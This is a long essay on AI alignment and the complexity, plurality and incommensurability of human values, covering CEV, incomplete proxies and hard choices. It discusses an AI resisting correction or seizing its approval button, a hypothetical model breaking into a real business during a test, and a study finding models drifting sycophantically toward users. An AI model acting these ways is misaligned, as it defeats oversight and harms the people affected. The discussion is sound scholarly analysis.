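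Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, calls these first-order choices. Second-order choices concern who has the authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process. A company could ask thousands of people in fifty countries to rate answers for helpfulness, and call the result pluralistic. If the company alone chose helpfulness as the standard, the project would still serve one value. Kasirzadeh calls this "pluralistic value-washing", and proposes that developers publish "value cards" that record their choices at both levels.

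Her criticism is fair, but the theories she recommends in the talk would fill only part of the gap. Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic values, both from psychology, could help a developer decide what to ask people about. They would not help determine whether two values have a common measure, because a survey of what people care about does not answer that question.

Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating pluralism as good for everyone contradicts pluralist principles. Whether it does depends on which pluralism she means. If she means the principle that no group should impose its outlook on others, then imposing pluralism is awkward. But Berlin's pluralism is a claim about what values are like, so he could hold that it is true everywhere without contradicting himself. For example, he could hold that liberty and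 equality conflict even in societies that don't recognize the conflict.

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is explicitly about disagreement. He thinks theorists' main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection "despite widespread variation in people's moral beliefs". Theorists need not first discover which moral principles are true. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he bases this on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Rawls thought that people who are free to think for themselves will reach different moral views, and that this doesn't show that any of them is unreasonable.

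In the interview, Gabriel also warns against choosing principles by survey. People have agreed on moral views that turned out to be wrong, so even if everyone on Earth accepted a principle, we could still ask whether they should. His fair principles must therefore be ones people would endorse after reflection, and knowing what they already believe isn't enough to identify them.

Gabriel doesn't confuse disagreement with complexity or pluralism, but his answer to disagreement leaves the problems raised by the other two unsolved. Suppose everyone endorses two principles, that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, and a frightened patient asks it how long she has to live. The AI still has to decide how much to tell her. It also needs to know what counts as kindness to a dying person, which may take a very long description. A fair procedure could settle who gets to answer these questions,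 but they would still have to answer them.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) explicitly separates some of these problems. An AI can fail the people it acts for because its objective doesn't match what they want, because they can't see what it is doing, or because they want different things. Fixing one of these failures need not fix the others, so LaCroix argues that agreement on a fair procedure would reduce conflict over authority but would not fix badly specified objectives or hidden behaviour. Complexity creates the problem of an objective that leaves out part of what people care about, which LaCroix treats separately from disagreement.

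Berlin's problem has no clear place in this scheme. LaCroix writes that pluralistic alignment tries to model "value pluralism itself", but then describes differing sets of values "held by different principals", the people for whom the AI acts. For a single person, LaCroix compares the machine's objective with that person's "true objective". A judge who is torn between justice and mercy may not have one. Even if her machine copied her values exactly, showed her everything it did and answered to nobody else, she would still not know what to tell it to do with the thief.

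## What does complexity imply for building AI, and how well has the claim held up?

A judge torn between justice and mercy has nothing definite to tell her machine about the thief. If the complexity claim is true and pluralism is false, her values may settle every case, but they contain far more than she could write down.

### Learning, pointing and correcting

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains why a short list of moral principles would fail even if a machine obeyed it. He pictures a person's values as a sum, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ + ..., with one component for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Ten commandments might give the machine rough copies of the first ten components. It would then disregard *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅, and might protect people from harm at the expense of their liberty. He admits that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions,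 but thinks this is a minor problem compared with the missing components.

One alternative is value learning, in which a machine infers what people care about from their choices, examples or corrections. MIRI's technical agenda recommends this because human intentions are "a complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion" (quoted in Barnett 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*). Another is indirect definition, in which the designer describes how to find out the values instead of stating them. For example, a person could ask for a drink indirectly by saying "Bring me whatever I would choose if I could see into the fridge".

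Either method can go wrong, so people need to be able to correct the result. A machine with a fixed utility function has a reason to prevent that correction. If its function counts only happiness, and its owners plan to add freedom, it can predict that the change will lead to less happiness. Yudkowsky says he saw this difficulty as soon as he asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong on the first try.

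Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A contract to renovate a house can't mention everything the builders might find behind the walls, so the parties may leave gaps for a court to fill later, when it will know more. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect statement of an AI's goals is likewise "routinely not possible", and that researchers should design AI systems on the assumption that their stated goals will be incomplete.

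### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's own indirect definition is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, which is what he would want if he knew the facts, is to take box B. An AI following CEV would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

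Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread means nobody can predict the answer. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to Fred as he is now.

CEV considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. When people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable and muddled, the AI should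 call a programmer or shut down safely.

The proposal assumes that people's reflective wishes would largely cohere, at least on the most important matters. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes only a modest version of this assumption. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI would then stop people from being turned into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the procedure found no agreement even about paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly definition of extrapolation.

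That suspicion is reasonable about paperclips, but as a general policy it would let a defender of CEV explain away any amount of real disagreement. Berlin thought that even wholly rational people with clear ideas would be unable to answer some questions with certainty. An AI that measured muddle might put the judge's conflict between justice and mercy in the same category as Fred's banana, although the judge isn't confused.

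Combining the wishes of many people can also go badly wrong. In one scheme, they bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a person picked at random decides everything. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, that the rest would choose heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, the random choice is worth

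0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the other 99 per cent. They would do better to give the 1 per cent every resource in the universe in return for not creating hell.

Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. He would start with a machine that performs a limited task and attempt CEV only once people were very confident they could give an AI a complicated goal.

### What happens to the goods that nobody mentions

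Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled mathematically what can happen when a goal is incomplete. A human cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The human can describe only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. She gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends only on those *J* attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

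They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it further to gain a little more of something in the proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of users' engagement (*B*), the diversity of the videos (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). True utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, and limits on attention and space require that

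*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is just *A* + *B*. Suppose the site starts with plenty of both, and the robot gradually trades them for revenue and engagement:

| Stage | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

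The robot does good work until the middle stage, but it keeps going and leaves the designers worse off than if they had never switched it on, even though the proxy rises throughout.

In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, because lowering them further would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the damage has no limit. Roughly, any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing an incomplete proxy will then eventually push utility below any given level. This can happen when extra revenue becomes less and less valuable while each further loss of well-being still does harm.

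One of their remedies is to forbid the robot to change anything outside the proxy. With the same numbers, *C* and *D* stay at 7, and their squares use 98 of the 100 units. *A* and *B* already use the other 2, so the robot can do neither harm nor good.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each step, the human names the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase takes. Here, an attribute at level *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so *A* + *B* is the right proxy. At the middle stage, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the human switches the robot off, with true utility at 20. For this to work, the robot must move slowly enough for her to react, and it must not waste resources or interfere with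 her control. If the robot might wreck the community for a trivial gain in revenue, the safest choice is never to run it.

Updating the proxy guarantees an improvement but not always the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies leads to the best result, given some further assumptions about the shape of the two functions. In each round, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot changes only those. On the video site, the robot could first trade *C* for *A* until both were 5, raising true utility to 18, and then do the same with *D* and *B*, raising it to 20. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among those that discuss limiting how strongly a machine optimizes.

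The theorems are about omitting a good, which can do much more damage than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue double. The robot then chooses about 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 for each of the others. True utility is 18.9, or 94 per cent of the best possible.

The model also shows how values can be fragile without being incommensurable. Its several goods conflict, since no available state has the maximum of each. But one true utility function ranks every state, and the sensitivities determine an exact rate of exchange between any two goods at every point. The human uses these rates whenever she updates the proxy. If her values left some states unranked, she might have no such rates to use.

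### How wrong is slightly wrong?

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that a learned description of human values would leave out anything as important as consciousness. She compares the problem to describing a face. Someone writing the description by hand might forget to mention nostrils. A program trained on thousands of photographs also makes mistakes, but its output usually looks very much like a face. The best-known examples of fragility resemble the forgotten nostrils, because they come from a writer imagining what someone else's written description might leave out.

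Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would suddenly take over the world with permanently fixed values. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep changing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct them fast enough. Companies and political movements already pursue aims that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them.

In a review of this debate, Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued that the two sides were often answering different questions. He defines fragility as how much worse the future gets if we slightly change the aims of whoever is steering it, which depends on what we change and what happens next. Two people can agree on the size of the error but disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a single machine that maximises a faulty utility function and the other imagines many imperfect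 systems that keep one another in check. Turner adds that a future which nothing steers towards human values will probably lack them, with or without AI, so further premises are needed to show that aligning AI is hard.

Turner also mentions a result that helps to show which errors matter. Suppose a learned utility function is never wrong by more than a small amount ε about any outcome. The machine chooses X, although Y is truly the best. It must have scored X at least as high as Y, so

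true value of X ≥ learned score of X − ε ≥ learned score of Y − ε ≥ true value of Y − 2ε.

However powerful the machine is, the mistake costs at most 2ε. A description that is slightly wrong about everything is therefore fairly harmless.

The danger comes from a description of human values that is nearly right about familiar outcomes but badly wrong about a few strange ones, because a powerful optimizer will search the strange ones too. Grace's analogy is weaker here, as one of her readers pointed out. A program that generates typical faces does well, but if we search every possible picture for the one a face detector scores highest, we may find something that no person would call a face. Learning makes a machine's description less likely to omit a whole value, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be small everywhere, as the calculation requires.

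### Are other people's values close enough?

Alignment writers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the argument sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be disastrous. It could therefore apply to differences between humans as well as between humans and machines.

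Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated the best possible experience forever, or one in which people had wonderful experiences of things that weren't real. Yudkowsky used both futures as examples of losing nearly all value. If the friends still held these views after reflection and had enough power, they would be about as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a paperclip maximizer. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

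One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". CEV depends on a weaker version of this hypothesis, because the AI acts only where people's wishes overlap. But if small differences between people matter as much as the argument suggests, the overlap may contain little more than a wish to stay alive and be left alone.

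Taken far enough, the argument implies that you should trust nobody with the future except yourself as you are now, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks many people would create something far better than paperclips. If he is right, it may be because small differences in values matter less than the argument implies, in which case an AI with slightly different values might be tolerable too. Or it may be because something keeps human values unusually close together, and we would need to know what that is before we could tell whether a machine trained on human writing shares it.

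### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Matthew Barnett argues that language models rarely make this sort of mistake. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote in 2023, usually did what its users meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

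Barnett says that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI predicted it would be hard to produce a usable function for rating how good any outcome is, not that AI would fail to *understand* human values. He thinks GPT-4 came close to being such a function. A machine might understand our values but stay silent or lie about them, whereas anyone can ask a language model whether an outcome is good and read the answer. He concludes that complexity rules out only "extremely naive approaches to alignment", such as writing a utility function by hand.

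This doesn't refute the complexity claim. A large language model contains many billions of numbers, so its success at representing human values doesn't show that they have a short description. The program that trains the model is much shorter, but the model gets most of its information about values from the enormous quantity of human writing it is trained on. Barnett's argument does more to weaken the inference that, because values take long to describe, it will be hard to get a good description into a computer. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early.

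Barnett's critics answer that representing values is different from acting on them. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, recalls people arguing that an AI could of course work out what humans value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

Barnett thinks a reliable judge of outcomes would make this easier, because engineers could train another AI to do what the judge approves of. Yudkowsky replies that the judge must be something physical, such as a person pressing a button, and that a clever enough machine could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expects people to keep control of the judge, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. Some critics also say that ordinary human judgment is too crude a target for a very powerful optimizer. Barnett answers that this sets a higher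 standard than the parable did, because the parable was about capturing the judgments you would make yourself.

A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. That leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computer systems and tells it that everything it sees is simulated, but a configuration error connects it to the internet. The model notices signs that one of its targets is a real business and breaks in anyway.

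If the same model could explain, when asked, why nobody should break into a real business, ignorance of human values would not be the cause of the break-in. The false information about the simulation would partly explain it, since breaking into an imaginary business harms nobody, but wouldn't excuse the model for disregarding the signs that the business was real. Such a case would support Barnett's critics, because knowing what people care about would not have stopped the model. But it would also be compatible with Barnett's claim about what models usually do. To settle the disagreement, we would need to know how often such cases happen and whether people can catch them in time.

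### How narrow is the target?

Even an AI that acted on decent values might achieve only a small part of what is possible. In *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) suggests that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that if we do survive, we should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing every threat to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent × 10 per cent), while ensuring the best feasible future if we survive would gain 72 per cent (80 per cent × 90 per cent). MacAskill offers the numbers as rough illustrations, and is unsure how much anyone can do to improve the long-term future.

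In one of the essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a very good future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and argue that the island of such futures is small. One of their reasons is that value may be a product of several factors. Suppose there are seven, and a future scores 90 per cent on each. Multiplying the scores gives 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, which is just below the threshold, whereas averaging them would give 90 per cent, which is well above it. Wei Dai's question about whether values add or multiply therefore matters here too.

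This is a milder claim than fragility. A future at 48 per cent keeps far more of what matters than a universe of unconscious machines would, and MacAskill says that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall far short of the best. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like. Rather than try to describe it more exactly, he would aim for a state of society that keeps many options open and can guide itself towards better outcomes as people learn more.

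Moorhouse and MacAskill sensibly add "if applicable" to their percentages. Saying that one future has half the value of another requires a scale that measures both, and a strict pluralist would deny that liberty, knowledge and friendship can always be measured on the same scale.

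## What does incommensurability imply for building AI?

A hospital that wants a machine to recognise kindness towards dying patients can show it more examples. This may not work, but it is the right sort of remedy for complexity, because the machine has an answer to learn, even if it is a long one. However, more examples cannot teach it how much honesty makes up for a given loss of kindness if no exact amount does.

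Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines ethics experts who are certain and agree about which values matter, and who also agree that several ways of weighting them are permissible. Even with no disagreement or uncertainty to resolve, a machine with one exact set of weights would depart from the experts' view, because it would rank one option best where they think none is.

### What each claim asks of a designer

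Conflict between values does not require a different kind of objective. A program can correctly advise the mayor to build her highway even though the town will lose its forest. But the designer should make the program also list what each option sacrifices, because the scores alone, such as 81 for the highway and 78 for the forest, don't show the mayor what she would be giving up.

Unranked options are a problem for the objective itself, because a single score has to rank every pair. Wang describes how a self-driving car's software scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, then picks the best. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment. Yet the score ranks every pair of paths, including pairs on which nobody has a view.

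People may also value making some choices themselves, which is a reason not to let a machine make them even if it would choose well. A woman might want to pick her own career even if a machine could pick a better one. If the careers have a ranking, she has to weigh this wish against the benefits of the better career. If they have no ranking, the machine can't pick a better one, so she has much less reason to let it choose.

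### Objectives with gaps in them

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about people should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He started from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. These theorems show that no ranking of such outcomes can satisfy a short list of principles that most people find compelling. As replacements, Eckersley considered a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and a set of complete orderings, each with a probability of being the right one.

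The obvious way to use the probabilities brings back the original problem. Suppose the machine gives two scoring rules a 50 per cent chance each and maximises the average score. The average is itself a single score, so the machine again ranks every pair of options. To leave some pairs unranked, it has to treat disagreement between the rules about a pair as a reason not to rank it.

Also in 2018, Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed that a machine should keep a separate score for each objective and combine the scores with a rule more flexible than a weighted sum. For example, the rule might require a minimum level of safety before counting usefulness, so that a plan's usefulness can't make up for a lack of safety. But if the rule always ranks one of any two plans higher or ties them, the machine's ranking is as complete as one based on a weighted sum.

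A machine can instead identify the Pareto frontier, where no option beats another on every objective, without ranking the options on it. Wang points out that the frontier includes far too many options. If the objectives are preventing the Holocaust and eating cake, then preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the frontier because each does better on one objective, even though nobody finds the choice between them hard. Options that are exactly equal overall can also be on the frontier together, so it does not distinguish options that tie from options that cannot be ranked.

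Written principles do not avoid the difficulty either. Some developers train language models to follow a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. Spizzirri observes that telling a model to be helpful and harmless does not settle what it should do when the two conflict. According to Wang, training settles this because it uses a scoring model that has already combined the objectives.

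Wang suggests giving the machine several utility functions, or scoring rules, with slightly different weights. The machine would treat a disagreement between them as a sign of a hard choice. Wang does not test this idea. It would be slower and more expensive than using a single score, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are permissible.

### One liver, two patients

Wang takes an example from a study of how to distribute donated livers in the United States. Sending livers farther helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but a long journey can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, discarded those that another policy beat, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital.

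Suppose a machine uses a rule of this kind to compare two patients. One has an urgency of 30 and is 100 km away, and the other has an urgency of 36 and is 500 km away. Suppose also that any penalty from 1 to 2 points per 100 km is defensible and that nothing singles out one as correct.

| Penalty per 100 km | Nearby patient | Distant patient | Distant patient, urgency 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29 | 31 | 32 |
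| 2 points | 28 | 26 | 27 |

The two penalties favour different patients, and they still do if the distant patient becomes slightly sicker. This shows that the two options are unranked rather than tied, because a slight change would break a tie. The machine could respond in several ways.

It could follow a fixed weight. With a penalty of 1.4, the distant patient wins by 29 to 28.6. This is quick and consistent, and anybody can check the sum. But if a thousand similar pairs come up, the distant patient gets the liver in all thousand. With a penalty of 1.6, the nearby patient would get it every time, and nobody can justify choosing one penalty over the other.

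The machine could pick at random. Each patient would have the same chance, and over a thousand cases the livers would divide about evenly. Wang notes that random picking is fast, uses few resources and may be fairer, but that it seems wrong for a choice like the one Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced, between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang allows a coin toss when options are incomparable, when the facts are unknown, or when a concept is vague. When two options are on a par, she thinks that relation alone never permits one, though an outside reason such as saving time might. This seems too strict for the two patients. If neither has the better claim to the liver, a lottery respects both claims, and it is hard to see what more either patient could demand. However, a machine that tosses coins over a series of linked choices needs to keep a record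 of what it has turned down, or it may end up with something worse after a series of swaps.

The AI could abstain, but then the liver would spoil and neither patient would get it, which is worse than giving it to either one. Abstaining makes sense when waiting does little harm, as when someone is planning a holiday.

Or it could refer the decision to the surgeon on duty. She can take responsibility for it, and she may have information the machine lacks, for example that the nearby patient developed a fever an hour ago. But the liver deteriorates while she decides. If the patients are unranked, she has no better answer to give, and after the third such call in one night she may start choosing at random.

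Most of these problems come from asking people too late. A public body could choose a penalty in advance, or a lottery for close cases, then publish its choice and review it. The machine would then follow a fixed rule chosen by accountable people, without presenting it as the one correct rule. It should still record the range of permissible penalties, so that the public body can see how many patients' treatment depended on which penalty in that range it chose. A similar arrangement suits the self-driving car, which cannot consult anybody while it is rounding a bend.

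### Handing the choice back

Chang thinks that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which she and a team of engineers and philosophers are testing this on simplified models. In recruitment, their system would rank most candidates itself and flag the pairs that are on a par. The hiring committee would then say what matters most for the post, and its answer would shape the outcome and the algorithm from then on.

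The last step needs care because a committee that favours a gifted teacher over a gifted researcher this year has not decided to do so every year. If the algorithm keeps applying that choice without consulting the committee again, it turns a single decision into a fixed weight.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), a student interviewer suggests that a machine which ignores hard choices would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares it to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who accepted them all would become the person the parents wanted. She explains that when our reasons don't settle which of two careers to choose, we can commit ourselves to one, and the commitment creates a new reason in its favour. She thinks no machine can do this for us.

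The comparison with parents is persuasive even for readers who doubt that anyone can create a reason by committing to something. It explains why a person might want to choose between law and philosophy for herself, but not why a surgeon should be the one to choose between two patients. The surgeon isn't deciding who to become, and the patients may well prefer a published rule to her personal commitment. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure and the values at stake, not on how much is at stake or whether the decision is personal. But if choosing for oneself is one of those values, then whose life it is also matters.

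Wang raises two further objections to Chang's proposal. The first is that people have let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them for decades without requiring the programs to detect hard choices. The second is that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. Wang also thinks Chang overlooks language models, which can often identify a choice as hard and explain why. In Wang's view, such a model predicts what people would say and does not weigh the options itself. That difference may not matter much to somebody who only wants advice, since an accurate warning that neither of two careers is better is useful however the model produced it.

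The machine could also settle the matter as people sometimes do, by reflecting until it has a preference. Wang thinks no known technology allows this. If one did, people would have to trust a machine that revised its own objectives, and Wang leaves open whether the benefits would justify the risk.

### What forced choices teach a machine

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A person who finds the answers incomparable still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that she will look irrational to a machine that assumes her preferences are complete.

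This matters for safety because it affects a result about when a robot will let people overrule it. Suppose a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to allow the plan. The plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10, and stopping it is worth 0.

- If the robot acts alone, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
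- If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, she allows only the good plan, and the value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If it defers to someone who is wrong half the time, she allows half of the good plans and half of the bad ones, and the value is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.

The robot should defer to the reliable person and ignore the unreliable one. If it sees someone reverse her choice between two incomparable options, it may wrongly classify her as unreliable, even though she would spot a harmful plan at once. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of her must allow for incomplete preferences. A designer could also stop the robot from using an error rate it learned from hard choices to interpret easy ones.

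An obvious remedy is to let people answer "neither". Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, discusses a project that asked people to compare images of public spaces on six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The project collected 37,710 comparisons, combined them by majority vote, and trained an image generator on the results. People preferred the trained generator's images to the original's more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer could mean that the images were ambiguous, that their merits balanced, or that they did not show enough to judge. Pairs of winners and losers, the format used for training, can't represent any of these cases. Mushkani recommends keeping records of dissent and giving the people affected a right to have the categories revised.

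Wang doubts that a separate box for "incommensurable" would help, because most people have never learned to tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Researchers might partly solve this problem by improving one option slightly and asking again, as in the small improvement argument. A second "neither" would suggest that the options are unranked, although the person could also be unsure.

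Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion in their 2024 paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think machines should follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people concerned would negotiate, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A machine tutor, for example, might have a duty to let a pupil struggle with a problem even when the pupil would prefer the answer. Wang replies that such norms can leave options unranked too. The tutor's duties to encourage the pupil and to assess her honestly may conflict over a poor essay, and the role may not settle how much honesty to give up. But a role can settle some things that preferences leave open, including who should decide when its norms don't determine what to do.

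Benavoli and colleagues also want an instruction to shut down to take strict priority over a machine's task, so that no amount of useful work could justify disobeying it. This is attractive because, with a weighted sum, enough useful work would always outweigh obedience. But when outcomes are uncertain, strict priority for shutdown has the same drawback as strict priority for liberty. The machine would abandon any task to make future disobedience very slightly less likely, so designers would have to say which risks are too small to count.

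### Deliberating, and letting disagreement show

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* proposes a system that would generate arguments from several moral perspectives and weigh them in ordinary language. In one example, a care robot looks after Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off treatment he needs. Sedating him would prevent injury but could harm him psychologically, and restraining him would violate his autonomy. After weighing these concerns, the robot gives him the smallest effective dose of sedative, guides him gently and reassures him.

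Deliberation can help by finding a new option that gives up less than those on the original list. It can also show that the machine has misunderstood the situation, in which case the weights it learned beforehand will be wrong. But deliberation doesn't guarantee a ranking, and the machine still has to do something if two plans remain unranked after every argument. Deliberation is also slow, so the proposal is to have the deliberating system train a faster one for emergencies. The faster system would have to rely on what it had already learned.

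*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes that a model in conversation should state the limits of its own view, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions, and both scored poorly on revising their positions for principled reasons. Pointing out conflicts could help torn users as well as confident ones, because the model would not push a torn user towards whichever side she mentioned last.

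### Do language models rank everything?

If values leave gaps, we might expect systems that learn from human writing to have gaps too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question ten times in each order, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. With 124,750 possible pairs, they sampled about 9,000 and used the answers to give each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*. On their model, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

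Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. It gives one half when the averages are equal, and rises towards 1 as *x* pulls ahead.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested the utilities on pairs they had held back. They report that for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0 per cent of the time, against 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a preference cycle was below 1 per cent. The preferences of more capable models generally fitted a utility function better.

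These results are good evidence that the answers are not random and are close to transitive, but much weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but somebody who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has a complete ranking and no decisiveness. They acknowledge that an agent might have no view on some pairs, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate this.

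Their treatment of undecided answers shows the difficulty. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A", and they count such answers as a 50–50 preference, which makes the utilities fit better across many models. But GPT-4o could give the same answers if $3,000 and the car were unranked, because an extra $7,000 may be large enough to make the money preferable anyway. Offering $3,100 would have been a better test. If the model was indifferent at $3,000, it should now take the money, and if it still answered "A" in both orders, the pair might be unranked.

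The statistical model could also hide such a gap. Suppose the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.1. The formula predicts that the better one wins 92 per cent of the time if each utility has a spread of 0.05, but only 53 per cent of the time if each has a spread of 1. So when small improvements to an option barely change how often it wins, the model can fit this as a noisy utility, and the gap doesn't show up.

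Later work has confirmed the pattern but questioned its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* fitted utilities for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and predicted held-out choices with 94.4 per cent average accuracy. However, it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* had models choose between realistic tasks, and also found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It objects that the original study mostly asked about abstract or unrealistic outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak, and cites other 2026 work that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

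The word "completeness" can also mislead here. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* measures it as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. A model that always replied "A" would get a perfect score, whatever the options were. Wang objects that this whole line of research assumes every pair of options has a ranking or a tie, and so could not discover that some have neither.

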